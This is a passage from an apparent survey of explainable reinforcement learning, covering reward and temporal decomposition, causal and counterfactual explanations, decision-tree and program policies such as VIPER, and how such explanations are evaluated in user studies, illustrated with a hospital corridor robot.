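A nurse who asks why a robot slowed down in the corridor usually has an alternative in mind. She may mean "why didn't it keep going?" or "why didn't it take the other corridor?", and these questions can have different answers. Researchers have tried to answer them by splitting an action's Q-value into parts for each type of reward, tracing the action's effects through a causal graph, and showing a situation in which the agent would have acted differently.

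### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

Designers often build a reward from several parts, such as a bonus for delivering medicines and a penalty for collisions, and add them up before the agent receives them. Reward decomposition keeps the parts separate:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{c} Q_c(s,a)$$

Here c stands for a kind of reward, and Q_c is the future reward of that kind that the agent expects. Suppose the corridor robot has two kinds, with the cost of lost time counted under delivery:

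| Action | Delivery | Collision | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 10.0 | −4.0 | 6.0 |
| Slow down | 9.0 | −1.8 | 7.2 |
| Detour | 7.5 | −0.5 | 7.0 |

Slowing down earns 1.0 less delivery reward than keeping speed but lowers the expected collision penalty by 2.2, so the collision penalty decided that choice. Compared with the detour, slowing down earns 1.5 more delivery reward but raises the expected collision penalty by 1.3. The robot preferred slowing down to the detour because it saves time, even though it is riskier. A nurse who heard only that the robot "slowed down to avoid a collision" would wrongly think that slowing down was safer than the detour. A manager who saw the table might decide that the collision penalty was too small.

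The network needs a separate output for each kind of reward. The agent adds up these outputs for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The outputs are therefore an intrinsic explanation, since the agent uses them to choose. The drawback is that designers have to plan for this before training. Separate outputs seem to have little effect on performance. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues found that a driving agent with separate outputs earned about as much reward as an ordinary one.

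The parts are accurate forecasts only if they are all based on the same later actions. If the collision output is based on always doing whatever best avoids collisions, while the delivery output is based on always taking the fastest route, the two numbers describe different behaviors, and the robot will follow neither. Septon and colleagues trained each output individually, which seems to have this effect. The bars would still show the values the agent compares, but both would overestimate what it will get.

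### What people learned from reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward decomposition in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* with 124 people who had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four parts of the map. At each of 14 decision points, they predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group saw only this, while the others also saw saliency maps, bars for six kinds of reward, or both. At the end, the researchers scored each participant's description of how the agent made its decisions.

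Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars gave better descriptions than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The difference for saliency maps was smaller and not significant (p = 0.086).

The predictions did not follow this pattern. At three decision points, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with none did best. One person with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both explanations tried to take everything into account and guessed wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. At another decision point, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong. The agent's choice there depended on its own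 health, which the saliency maps highlighted.

The bars also exposed a fault. The agent predicted heavy penalties for damaging its own side even when it attacked an enemy, although after training it appeared never to attack its own side unless it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues traced this to training, when the agent sometimes acted at random and hit friendly objects. Its Q-values therefore included penalties for such future accidents, and still did after training, when the random actions had stopped. Only eight participants noticed the problem, and all of them had seen the bars.

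The corridor robot's −4.0 could likewise include collisions caused by random moves it no longer makes. The table would then correctly show why the robot slowed down but exaggerate the danger to the nurse.

Septon and colleagues combined reward bars with policy summaries in two experiments, one with a simulated motorway (127 participants after exclusions) and one with Pacman (159). Participants watched clips chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, with or without reward bars, and judged which of two rewards an agent preferred or whether it was indifferent. In both experiments, people who saw the bars did significantly better than people who saw only clips. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and combining it with bars was not significantly better overall than using bars alone.

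Showing people both bars and HIGHLIGHTS situations may have helped when an agent's rewards were close in value. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both identified this preference 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars with random situations, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips and 18% for random clips.

These experiments show that people can read an agent's priorities from bars, but the task strongly favoured the method. In Pacman, the researchers worked out each agent's true preferences partly from its Q-values, which the bars also display. They showed bars only for the action the agent chose, so participants couldn't see what it would have gained or lost by doing something else. People who saw bars weren't noticeably more satisfied or confident than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips.

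Bars can still show people an agent's priorities, which a list of rewards can't. One Pacman agent received 1 point for an ordinary pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost, yet it concentrated on the pills because the maze contained so many of them. Someone who knew only the points would have guessed that it prioritized ghosts.

### Splitting the Q-value by time

If a treatment policy's only reward is for the patient's survival, its expected reward can't be split by type. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) split the expected reward by time instead. They modify the agent to predict each of its next N rewards separately, which is possible because a Q-value is a sum of discounted future rewards.

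The corridor robot's collision penalty of −1.8 might come almost entirely from the next two steps, as the robot passes the nurse, or it might build up gradually over the rest of the journey. The nurse could remove most of the risk by stepping aside in the first case, but not in the second.

The separate predictions can also show how confident the agent is. Suppose a delivery always earns 12 points. If the agent expects 6 points at step 20 and nothing at any other step, it in effect gives the delivery a 50% chance. If it expects 6 points at step 20 and 6 at step 21, it in effect treats the delivery as certain but equally likely to happen at either step. People can only interpret the predictions this way if they know which rewards are possible, because an expected 6 points could also mean a certain reward of 6.

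Towers and colleagues also use the method to measure which inputs matter for rewards at different times. The nurse's position would probably affect the robot's next few rewards, while the distance to the ward would affect later ones. An ordinary saliency map combines these effects in one picture.

### Experiential Explanations

Both kinds of decomposition change the agent's network. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) instead leave the agent unmodified and train additional networks alongside it, called influence predictors, one for each source of reward. When someone asks why the agent didn't take another action, the program simulates what would follow from each action, compares the influence predictors along the two paths, and puts the result into a sentence. In one example, the explanation is that going down would lead past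 dangerous blue obstacles, and that going up "feels safer".

In their first experiment, each influence predictor learned from this rule:

$$U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s',a')$$

This resembles Q-learning, but the absolute value turns penalties into gains. The predictor for a hazard therefore estimates how soon an agent trying to hit the hazard could reach it. This measures how near the hazard is, rather than how likely the real agent is to hit it. A robot that always passes a pillar safely would still get a high score every time it came near the pillar.

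The influence predictors also discounted the future much more heavily than the agent did, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.99. They gave a hazard seven steps away 1/64 of the weight of a hazard one step away, while the agent gave it 94%. An explanation might therefore leave out a distant hazard that had affected the agent's choice.

Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked fidelity by combining the influence predictors and comparing the action they favoured with the agent's action. The two matched 72% of the time in the first experiment and 73% in the second. In the first, agreement rose above 90% where the influences were strong.

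The first experiment had 81 participants, who predicted whether an agent on a small grid would go up or down on its way to a goal. The researchers made sure that everyone's initial guess was wrong by deciding only afterwards which objects were dangerous. They kept this assignment for two more rounds:

| Explanation | Both later predictions correct |
|---|---|
| Experiential Explanation | 85.7% |
| Average Q-values of the two paths | 66.7% |
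| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63.2% |
| None | 55.0% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows was significant. The Experiential Explanations were also the only ones that named the dangerous objects, which was most of what participants needed to know, so a label reading "blue is dangerous" might have worked just as well.

The second experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the agent gathered materials and made tools to reach a diamond. The researchers replaced the game's pictures with unrelated ones so that participants couldn't rely on their knowledge of Minecraft. Each of the 96 participants made one prediction, saw an explanation or none, and then made another prediction about a new situation. The share of correct predictions rose from 40.6% to 71.9% among people who saw Experiential Explanations, stayed at 28.1% among those who saw the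 agent's numerical values, and fell from 37.5% to 34.4% among those who saw no explanation.

That is a large gain, but the explanation listed what the agent would prioritize next, and the question was what it would do or avoid next, so part of the gain may only show that people understood the explanation's wording. In both experiments, Experiential Explanations got the highest average rating on every quality except trust.

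The method needs named sources of reward, access to the agent's training experience, and a simulator accurate enough to predict the results of an action the agent did not take. A hospital has no such simulator for a patient, so a claim about what a different dose would have done would be only as reliable as the model that predicted it.

### Following a graph of causes

Reward bars show the expected gains and losses from an action but not how the action causes them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a graph in which each node is a variable, such as the robot's speed, and each arrow means that one variable affects another when the agent takes a certain action. If the corridor robot slowed down, one chain of arrows would lead from its lower speed to a shorter stopping distance and then to a lower chance of collision. Another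 would lead to later arrival and a smaller delivery reward.

The method produces explanations as follows:

1. A person draws the graph by hand.
2. While the agent trains, a program uses its experience to fit equations for the arrows, such as how much stopping distance changes with speed.
3. To answer "why A?", the program follows the arrows from action A to the rewards. Long chains would overwhelm people, so it keeps only the first and last links.
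4. To answer "why not B?", it estimates the conditions under which B would have been the best choice, follows the arrows from B, and reports only what differs from the actual case.

In one example from the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent builds a supply depot, and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has one depot, and according to the model, barracks would be the better choice if it had three. The program therefore answers that the agent needs more depots, and that its goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

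Madumal and colleagues had 120 people watch agents play this game and found that participants predicted the agents' behavior better with causal explanations than with the other explanations tested. The effect on trust was not significant.

They also tested whether the fitted equations could predict an agent's actions and found them accurate enough, but *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022) criticizes the equations for predicting actions poorly. Even perfect equations would describe how actions affect the environment, not why the policy chose an action. If the robot slows down in response to shadows, the graph still gives "to avoid a collision" as the reason.

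Drawing the graph by hand also limits the method to tasks someone already understands well. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) learns the graph from data, but someone must still divide the environment into variables first.

### CausalXRL

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) learns a different kind of graph, for games in which one player controls many units. Experts choose the variables, such as the number of workers or barracks on each side. For every pair of variables, a program fits a model made of many small decision trees to predict how one will change, based on the other and all the remaining variables. It then raises the other variable from its average by one standard deviation, keeps the rest fixed, and measures how the prediction changes. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of its estimates of that change have the same sign. A global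 graph covers whole games, and a local graph shows how strong each effect is in one situation.

Keeping the other variables fixed rules out false causes only if the list includes the important ones. Suppose visitors and meal trolleys both fill the corridor at noon, and the robot slows down for the visitors. If the list includes trolleys but not visitors, the program will probably draw an arrow from trolleys to slowing down. Zhang and colleagues added elapsed time to their variables to reduce this problem, because many things in a game happen at the same stage without causing each other.

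Zhang and colleagues tested fidelity by using the local graphs to predict agents' actions. In CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole, the graphs were right 91.4% of the time, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary decision tree. In a simplified version of the strategy game MicroRTS, the graphs were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for the tree. The researchers describe the graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour and do not claim that they reproduce the network's computations.

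They also asked eight people with long experience of strategy games to predict what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS. Each participant answered questions under two conditions, with different questions in each. All eight answers were correct with a local graph, compared with four of eight without it, when participants could look back at earlier moments of the game and inspect SHAP values.

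The result is promising but weak. If each person answered once under each condition, four people did better with the graph and nobody did worse, and chance alone would produce a split this uneven one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the evidence exploratory. One expert was also confused by a pair of arrows showing that two types of unit each reduced the other. With a researcher's help, the expert understood that the arrows represented a trade-off, because the agent could spend its resources on only one of the two.

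### Altering the picture until the action changes

Causal graphs need named variables, which a camera image doesn't provide. *GANterfactual-RL* produces counterfactual explanations as pictures. Given an image and an action the agent didn't choose, it generates a similar image meant to make the agent choose that action. In one example, Pacman doesn't take the shortest route to a pill. In the altered image, a nearby ghost is gone and Pacman takes that route, which suggests it had been avoiding the ghost.

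The method trains two networks on images from the agent's own games, labelled with the action it took. A generator alters images. A second network learns to tell altered images from real ones and to guess which action the agent would take. Training penalizes the generator in three cases:

- The second network recognizes the image as altered.
- The second network guesses an action other than the requested one.
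- Changing the image back does not restore the original, which would mean that the generator had altered more than necessary.

The generator is thus trained to produce images for which the second network predicts the requested action, even if the agent would act differently. This may be one reason many altered images fail. When Huber, Demmler and colleagues tested the images, three Pacman agents chose the requested action in 46–59% of cases and two Space Invaders agents in 53–70%. With an earlier method, the rate was only 17–28%. A user who sees an altered image with the caption "here the agent would go right" would therefore often be misinformed. A program could easily prevent this by testing each image on the agent first and discarding those that don't produce the requested action.

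Even that check is flawed, because the generator produces only one frame, while these agents normally receive four successive frames that show how things are moving. The researchers repeated the single frame four times, so the agent received a scene in which nothing moved. For the corridor robot, a nurse walking towards it would appear to be standing still, and that alone could change its action.

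### Whether altered pictures helped people

In the user study for *GANterfactual-RL*, participants saw five situations for each of three Pacman agents and tried to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. One group saw only the situations. The other two could also move a slider to turn each situation into an altered image, made by the paper's new method for one group and by an earlier method for the other. Out of a maximum of three, participants scored an average of 0.8 without altered images, 1.18 with the earlier method and 1.65 with the new one, which was significantly better than both alternatives.

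This may overstate the benefit. The researchers recruited 30 people for each group but excluded anyone who never looked at an altered image, a rule that could only remove people from the groups that had such images. That left 23 people in the new method's group and all 30 in the group without altered images, so the new method's group may have been more diligent on average. The earlier method's score is also puzzling, because fewer than three in ten of its images led to the requested action. Perhaps any altered image helps people by drawing their attention to objects, whether or not those objects affect the agent's choice.

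Altered images did not help people choose which agent should play for them, either to score points or to survive. Knowing that an agent chases ghosts isn't enough to make that choice, because a person must also know whether chasing ghosts helps the agent score or survive. Participants were less satisfied with the earlier method's images than with no altered images, and the new method's images did not satisfy them more than either alternative. Some complained about visual errors in the images.

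Such errors matter more when they are hard to notice. A generator might remove the nurse from the corridor but leave her shadow on the floor. If the robot then kept its speed, that would be evidence that it does not respond to shadows. But a nurse who didn't notice the shadow would miss this, and the robot may behave differently in a real scene than in an impossible one.

There is also usually more than one change that would alter the action. The robot might have kept its speed if the nurse had been further away, if the corridor had been wider, or if she had worn a darker coat. *GANterfactual-RL* looks for the smallest change, measured in pixels, which isn't necessarily the most useful one. Moving the nurse back two metres alters many more pixels than darkening a few square centimetres of her coat, but only knowing about the distance would help her stay out of the robot's way.

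### What the world should have been like

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues look for changes people could make to the agent's surroundings. Their method starts with the action the user wanted. A world model, a network that predicts how situations develop, generates the situation this action would have led to. A reverse world model then generates the situation that should have come before that one. The researchers trained both models on the same recordings, but reversed the order of the steps for the reverse model.

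Suppose a nurse wanted the corridor robot to keep its speed. The first model might generate a picture of the robot further along the corridor, and the second a picture of the moment before, with nobody in front of the robot. She could infer that she was in its way. The generated situation is one that usually came before such a result in the recordings, but the policy might not have kept the robot's speed in it, so here too a developer would need to test the policy in that situation.

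The researchers tested this with the 70 people mentioned earlier, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a game based on Crafter. They used an invented recipe with ingredients such as lava, so that common sense wouldn't help. In each of four scenarios, something in the kitchen had changed since training, and participants had to pick the right object and the right description of what had happened to it. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16. Everyone saw a video and four still images, and 37 of the participants also saw generated images of what the agent would have needed:

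| What had changed | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| All scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

All of these differences were significant, and participants with generated images took no longer and found the task less demanding. But Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in a single kitchen that never changed. The generated images therefore mostly resembled the original kitchen, and participants could find the cause by comparing two pictures. A photograph of the original kitchen might have helped them almost as much. In more varied surroundings, the method would have no single original setting to reproduce. The researchers also expect its predictions to be less reliable for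 situations the agent rarely met in training.

The last scenario is closest to the failures that worry people most. The agent failed without an object that the recipe didn't require, much as the CoinRun agent depended on the end of the level. Even with generated images, almost three-quarters of participants missed this. People who saw the images also reported more trust, although they had just watched four failures. They may have meant that they trusted the error reports rather than the agent, since one survey question was about "the tool".

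Singh and colleagues hope that such explanations will let people control an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but their experiment only had participants identify the cause. Participants did not get to put the object back and see whether the agent could then make the coffee.

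## Policies written as trees, rules or programs

Some policies have a form that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, a list of rules or a short program. The two-question policy mentioned earlier for the corridor robot looks like this as a tree:

```
Is anyone within 4 metres?
├── no:  keep speed
└── yes: Is the other corridor free?
         ├── yes: detour
         └── no:  slow down
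```

The actions at the ends of the branches are the tree's leaves. Engineers could write the same policy as a rule list ("if nobody is within four metres, keep speed; otherwise, if the other corridor is free, detour; otherwise, slow down") or as a short program.

Developers can train a network and then fit a surrogate policy, a simpler, readable policy that imitates it, or they can train a readable policy directly on the reward. Of the 88 works on readable policies in the survey by Saulières, 34 train surrogates, half of them decision trees, and 54 learn a readable policy directly. The count of 54 is somewhat generous because it includes 20 works on policies that split a task into subtasks, eight of which were not mainly about readability.

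### VIPER: imitating a network with a tree

The obvious way to build a surrogate is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the recordings. But once the tree is in control, a single wrong action can lead to situations that never occurred in the recordings. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced, therefore also collects the situations that the tree gets itself into:

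1. Run the network in a simulator and record each state with the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training set from the records, picking states more often if a mistake there would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to the training set with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree in the simulator and record the states it reaches. Label each one with the action the network would have chosen there, and add it to the records.
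5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds and keep the best tree.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the return the network expects if it chooses the action itself. For a greedy policy, V(s) is simply the highest Q-value, so the weight is the same best-minus-worst score that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. VIPER is therefore four times as likely to draw a record of the encounter with the nurse as one of the empty corridor. It also has the same blind spot as HIGHLIGHTS. An encounter with the unnoticed wheelchair gets a low weight and the label "keep speed", and the tree copies the mistake.

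Bastani and colleagues constructed an example to show why the weights matter. An imitation that differs from the network in a tiny share of steps, but at a crucial moment, earns no reward, while one that differs in a much larger share earns almost the full reward. A method that only counted disagreements would rank the first imitation higher.

VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes (questions and leaves together) and played perfectly in Pong, CartPole and a simplified version of Pong. They were about a tenth the size of trees from an older method that didn't use the weights. In Pong, their inputs were quantities such as the ball's position instead of the screen image.

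The main purpose of these trees was formal verification. For the simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues had a program search for any starting position from which the ball would get past the tree's paddle. It found one, so they made the paddle slightly longer. They could then prove that the tree never loses, although they had changed the game rather than the policy.

### The gap between the tree and the network

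A surrogate explains the network only where the two agree. Suppose the corridor tree imitates the network, and the robot meets the nurse while the other corridor is free. The tree outputs "detour", but the robot slows down because the network rates that action slightly higher, so the tree can't explain what the robot did. Even when the tree and the network choose the same action, they may do so for different reasons, as in the earlier example of the shadow.

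Applying Rudin's advice to policies, the hospital could install the tree in the robot and discard the network. The nurse could then read the robot's actual policy, including its mistakes, and it would no longer matter that the tree began as an imitation of the network.

The drawback is that the robot now performs only as well as the tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the network poorly also performs poorly. If the robot uses a camera, some other program still has to turn the image into "someone is within four metres". That program is probably a neural network, so even a readable tree may act on a false reading that nobody can explain.

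### Training a tree directly

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights, each in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work for an ordinary tree, because moving the robot's threshold from 4.00 to 4.01 metres usually changes no action and so doesn't show which direction is better.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with trees whose questions have gradual answers:

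$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta \cdot x - \varphi)}}$$

Here x is the list of inputs, β (beta) gives each input a weight, φ (phi) is the threshold and α (alpha) sets how abruptly the answer changes. The result μ (mu) lies between 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The tree mixes its two branches in proportions set by μ, so a small change to a weight or threshold changes the output only a little, which lets ordinary training methods work.

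Suppose one question is whether the way is clear. The distance to the nearest person has a weight of 2 and the distance to the nearest trolley has a weight of 0.3, with φ = 8 and α = 1. If the nearest person is a nurse 3.5 metres away and the nearest trolley is 8 metres away, then β · x − φ = 7 + 2.4 − 8 = 1.4, and μ is 0.80. The robot's action probabilities are a weighted average, 80% from the "clear" branch and 20% from the other.

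Nobody could follow many such questions, so after training a program converts the tree:

- Each question keeps only the input with the largest weight.
- The program divides the threshold by that weight, giving 8 / 2 = 4. The question becomes "is the nearest person more than four metres away?"
- Each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

At 3.5 metres the converted tree gives "no", although the trained tree treated the way as mostly clear. Conversion can therefore change the policy, so engineers need to test the converted tree before using it.

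Silva and colleagues report that their gradual trees equalled or outperformed neural networks in every task they tested. The converted trees, which are the readable version, earned up to seven times the average reward of trees trained in batches by an older method. This comparison is only with other trees, so it doesn't establish that the converted trees were as good as a network.

The choice of training method also mattered in a test problem with four states. Q-learning could settle on any of five thresholds, only one of which was correct. A method that adjusts action probabilities directly could settle on only one threshold, which was very close to the correct value. In a user study, people rated converted trees and rule lists as more helpful for making decisions than a neural network, and used them more efficiently.

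### Readable in form, too large to follow

A tree of 999 nodes has 499 questions and 500 leaves. If the tree is well balanced, a patient person can find the action for one situation by answering about nine questions. To describe how the robot generally treats people, they would have to compare hundreds of paths. A large tree can therefore be useful for explaining individual decisions but not the policy as a whole.

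Some of this size is avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes trees smaller by using questions that combine several inputs, such as "is twice the distance to the person plus 0.3 times the distance to the trolley more than 8?" The tree needs fewer of these questions, but a nurse would find them hard to work out mentally.

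Testing with people is expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used automatic measures in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They produced about 40,000 surrogates of different kinds and measured how long a computer took to work out an action with each one and how many bytes it occupied. They used these measures to estimate how easily a person could work through the policy by hand. This allows far more comparisons than a user study could. But the researchers did not check the measures against people, and a short formula full of unexplained numbers would score well on both even if it were hard to understand.

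### Trees, text and programs as explanations

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, tested whether the format of an explanation matters when its content stays the same. Their 231 online participants watched a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and predicted what it would do next in four short clips. They then repeated the predictions with one of four descriptions of the car's policy: a decision tree, text generated from the tree, a simpler, better laid-out text, or a program made of if-else statements.

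People who saw the tree got about 1.3 more predictions right, out of four, than people who saw the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people who saw the basic text. But participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and they found the program hardest to use. The format had no significant effect on trust. Hospital staff who could choose a format would probably pick one that made the robot harder to predict.

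The less computer science experience people had, the more the simplified text improved their predictions compared with the tree and the program. More experienced people also saw less advantage in text over programs. Only 46 participants reported any experience, and they rated it themselves, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Still, a result in favour of trees may not hold in a hospital ward where hardly anyone has programmed.

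Before making any predictions, half the participants watched a video in which the car reached the finish, and the other half watched one in which it crashed. The same policy drove the car in both. Those who saw the crash had a more negative attitude to the agent, for example about whether using it was a good idea, but their predictions of its behaviour were not significantly worse. The crash may also have lowered trust, but the data did not meet the assumptions of the test that suggested this.

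The study has two important limits. Everyone received some explanation in the second round, so it can compare the formats but can't show how much any of them improves on watching the clips again. The policy was also a small tree that a person had specified for an earlier project, with at most three questions per decision. Trees learned from a network are often much larger, and a diagram with 500 leaves might well lose its advantage.

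### ReShap: trees built on nameless features

Decision trees need inputs that people understand, which a video game image doesn't provide. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to compress Atari images into 16 numbers. It records the agent's actions over 1,000 games, then fits decision trees and two kinds of weighted formula to the records as surrogates for the agent. It also calculates SHAP values to show which of the 16 numbers matter most. Unlike VIPER, ReShap never lets the surrogate act during training, so the surrogate doesn't learn to recover from its own mistakes.

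The resulting trees are easy to follow but explain little. The tree for Ms. Pac-Man first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but nobody knows what feature 13 represents. When Qian and colleagues had a language model describe a path through this tree in prose, it wrote that the agent chose action 7 because feature 13 exceeded its threshold while features 7 and 11 fell below theirs. The researchers acknowledge that the features lack meaning. They also cut the printed trees to three levels to keep them legible, but the scores they report are for the full trees.

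In both Atari games, one of the three training methods produced an agent that took the same action in every state. The agent's tree is a single leaf, which is unintentionally a very good explanation because a reader can see at once that the agent is useless.

Their experiments with LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, confirm Bastani and colleagues' point about counting disagreements. For one agent, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states, and one of the formulas did so in 73%. But the tree earned 46% of the network's reward, while the formula earned 198%. The formula would therefore be a much better policy to deploy, even though it explains this network slightly worse.

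In a test of the Ms. Pac-Man tree, fifty people answered four questions that each gave some feature values and asked which action the tree would choose. This tests whether people can follow a tree, not whether they understand the agent. The questions gave values for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts with feature 13, so they seem to belong to a different tree. The study is therefore poor evidence for Qian and colleagues' conclusion that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

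### Language-model explanations from a tree

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree as an intermediate step that the user never sees. The method fits a tree to an agent's behaviour, then gives a language model the path through the tree for the current situation and a description of the task, from which the model writes an explanation. For the corridor robot, the path would be "someone within four metres, other corridor not free", and the explanation might be "I slowed down because you were close and I couldn't go around".

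A test of tree-based explanations used a simulated rescue mission, in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Some agents explored every room before clearing anything, and others cleared rubble as soon as they found it. When both kinds of agent would make the same move, GPT-4 tended to treat the agent as clearing rubble. When the agent was in fact exploring, explanations based on the tree's path identified its strategy in 90% of cases. Explanations based on examples of the agent's behaviour, or on the task description alone, never did. These agents followed hand-written rules, which are easier for a tree to copy than a deep network's policy.

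In one study, 29 participants predicted the agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high with the path-based explanations as with no explanation, a plain-text version of the path, or example-based explanations. Explanations by a human expert did not lead to significantly better predictions, but participants preferred them.

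The language model sometimes invented facts. For example, it might tell the nurse that a trolley was blocking the other corridor when the tree's path contained nothing about a trolley. Using the path made such errors much rarer but did not eliminate them. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to mark anything false or illogical, and their marks were not significantly related to the actual errors. The estimate is imprecise, so some people may have been able to spot errors, but the study does not show that they could. Some participants liked explanations they recognized as not matching the agent's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of a different agent.

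Such a sentence could mislead a nurse about the policy, because the tree may differ from the network and the text may differ from the tree. The plain-text version of the path avoids the second problem, but it helped people less. A program could check each generated sentence against the path and reject any object or condition that isn't in it, but it couldn't detect a path that misrepresents the network.

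### Whether readability costs performance

Results for surrogates vary widely between tasks:

| Task | Surrogate | Reward compared with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, with named inputs | Tree by Bastani and colleagues | Equal |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Tree by Qian and colleagues | Almost equal |
| RoadRunner, an Atari chase game | Tree by Qian and colleagues | 99% and 103% for two agents |
| LunarLander | Tree by Qian and colleagues | 46%, 55% and 82% for three agents |
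| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Small policies by Kohler and colleagues | None solved the game |

ReShap's two near-perfect results are less impressive than they look, because a neural network still processes the images and only the final step is readable. The trees did worst on LunarLander, which has eight inputs with clear physical meanings, such as speed and angle. Such inputs make a tree easier to understand but evidently don't guarantee that it will perform well.

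Kohler and colleagues conclude that the best balance between readability and performance depends on the task. Their results don't support a general rule that readable policies perform worse, but the results on Seaquest suggest that some tasks need policies too complex for a person to follow easily. Part of the apparent trade-off also comes from the training methods. If VIPER's trees are larger than necessary, better algorithms should produce smaller ones that play just as well.

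Average reward in the training environment also does not measure some advantages of simple policies. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to drive a simulated racing car and then searched for short programs that behaved similarly. The programs could steer more smoothly than the network and transferred more easily to environments not used in training.

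Policies that earn the same reward can also differ in how easy they are to anticipate. Hospital nurses, for example, might choose a robot that always slows down near people over one that sometimes takes a detour, even if both deliver medicines equally fast. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe each candidate policy by a few meaningful attributes, remove any that are worse in every respect, and ask users to choose between the rest. They have so far tested this only with simulated preferences.

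## How explanations are tested with people

Most researchers who propose a way to explain a policy don't test it with people. Of the 238 papers that Saulières counted as directly within the field, only 55 (23%) included a user study. The earlier survey by Milani and colleagues found a similar share, 16 of 74. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers much prefer to measure fidelity and performance. But people can draw false conclusions from a faithful explanation, as they can with saliency maps.

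### Test tasks, and how to pass them without understanding

The studies described so far mostly gave people one of these tasks:

| Task | What it measures | How someone can pass without understanding the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Whether a person can anticipate the agent in one situation | Give the most common action every time, or say what they would do themselves |
| Identify the goal | Whether a person knows what the agent pursues over a whole run | Rule out implausible options, or spot one telltale sign |
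| Choose the better of two agents | Whether a person can judge which policy serves a purpose better | Guess, which works half the time, or read the score off the screen |
| Find a fault | Whether a person can spot wrong behaviour or its cause | Report everything that looks odd |
| Work with the agent | Whether person and agent achieve more together | Leave the work to a good agent, or improve through practice |

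If the corridor robot slows down in eight of ten encounters, a nurse who always answers "slow down" predicts 80% of its actions correctly without having to understand the robot. Asking people to predict the next action also rules out any explanation that mentions that action, since it would give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers point out that the task is also not very informative for agents that need hundreds of actions to reach a goal. They suggest asking about sub-goals instead, such as which ward the robot is heading for. But they know of no objective way to determine an agent's "true" sub-goal, so researchers might have to label each situation by hand.

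Participants' answers about an agent's goal are easier to score. Researchers train several agents with different rewards and count an answer as correct if it matches the agent's reward. But an agent can learn a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the right, so a participant who correctly described what it had learned would be marked wrong.

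In a fault-finding task, researchers need to measure both recall, the share of real faults that a person finds, and precision, the share of the person's reports that describe real faults. Someone who reports everything gets high recall but low precision.

Tests in which people work with the agent come closest to real use, but their results are the hardest to attribute to the explanation, because a team can often finish the job without an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers therefore also propose counting conflicts, for example how often a nurse and a robot block each other at a door.

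### Measured behaviour and people's ratings

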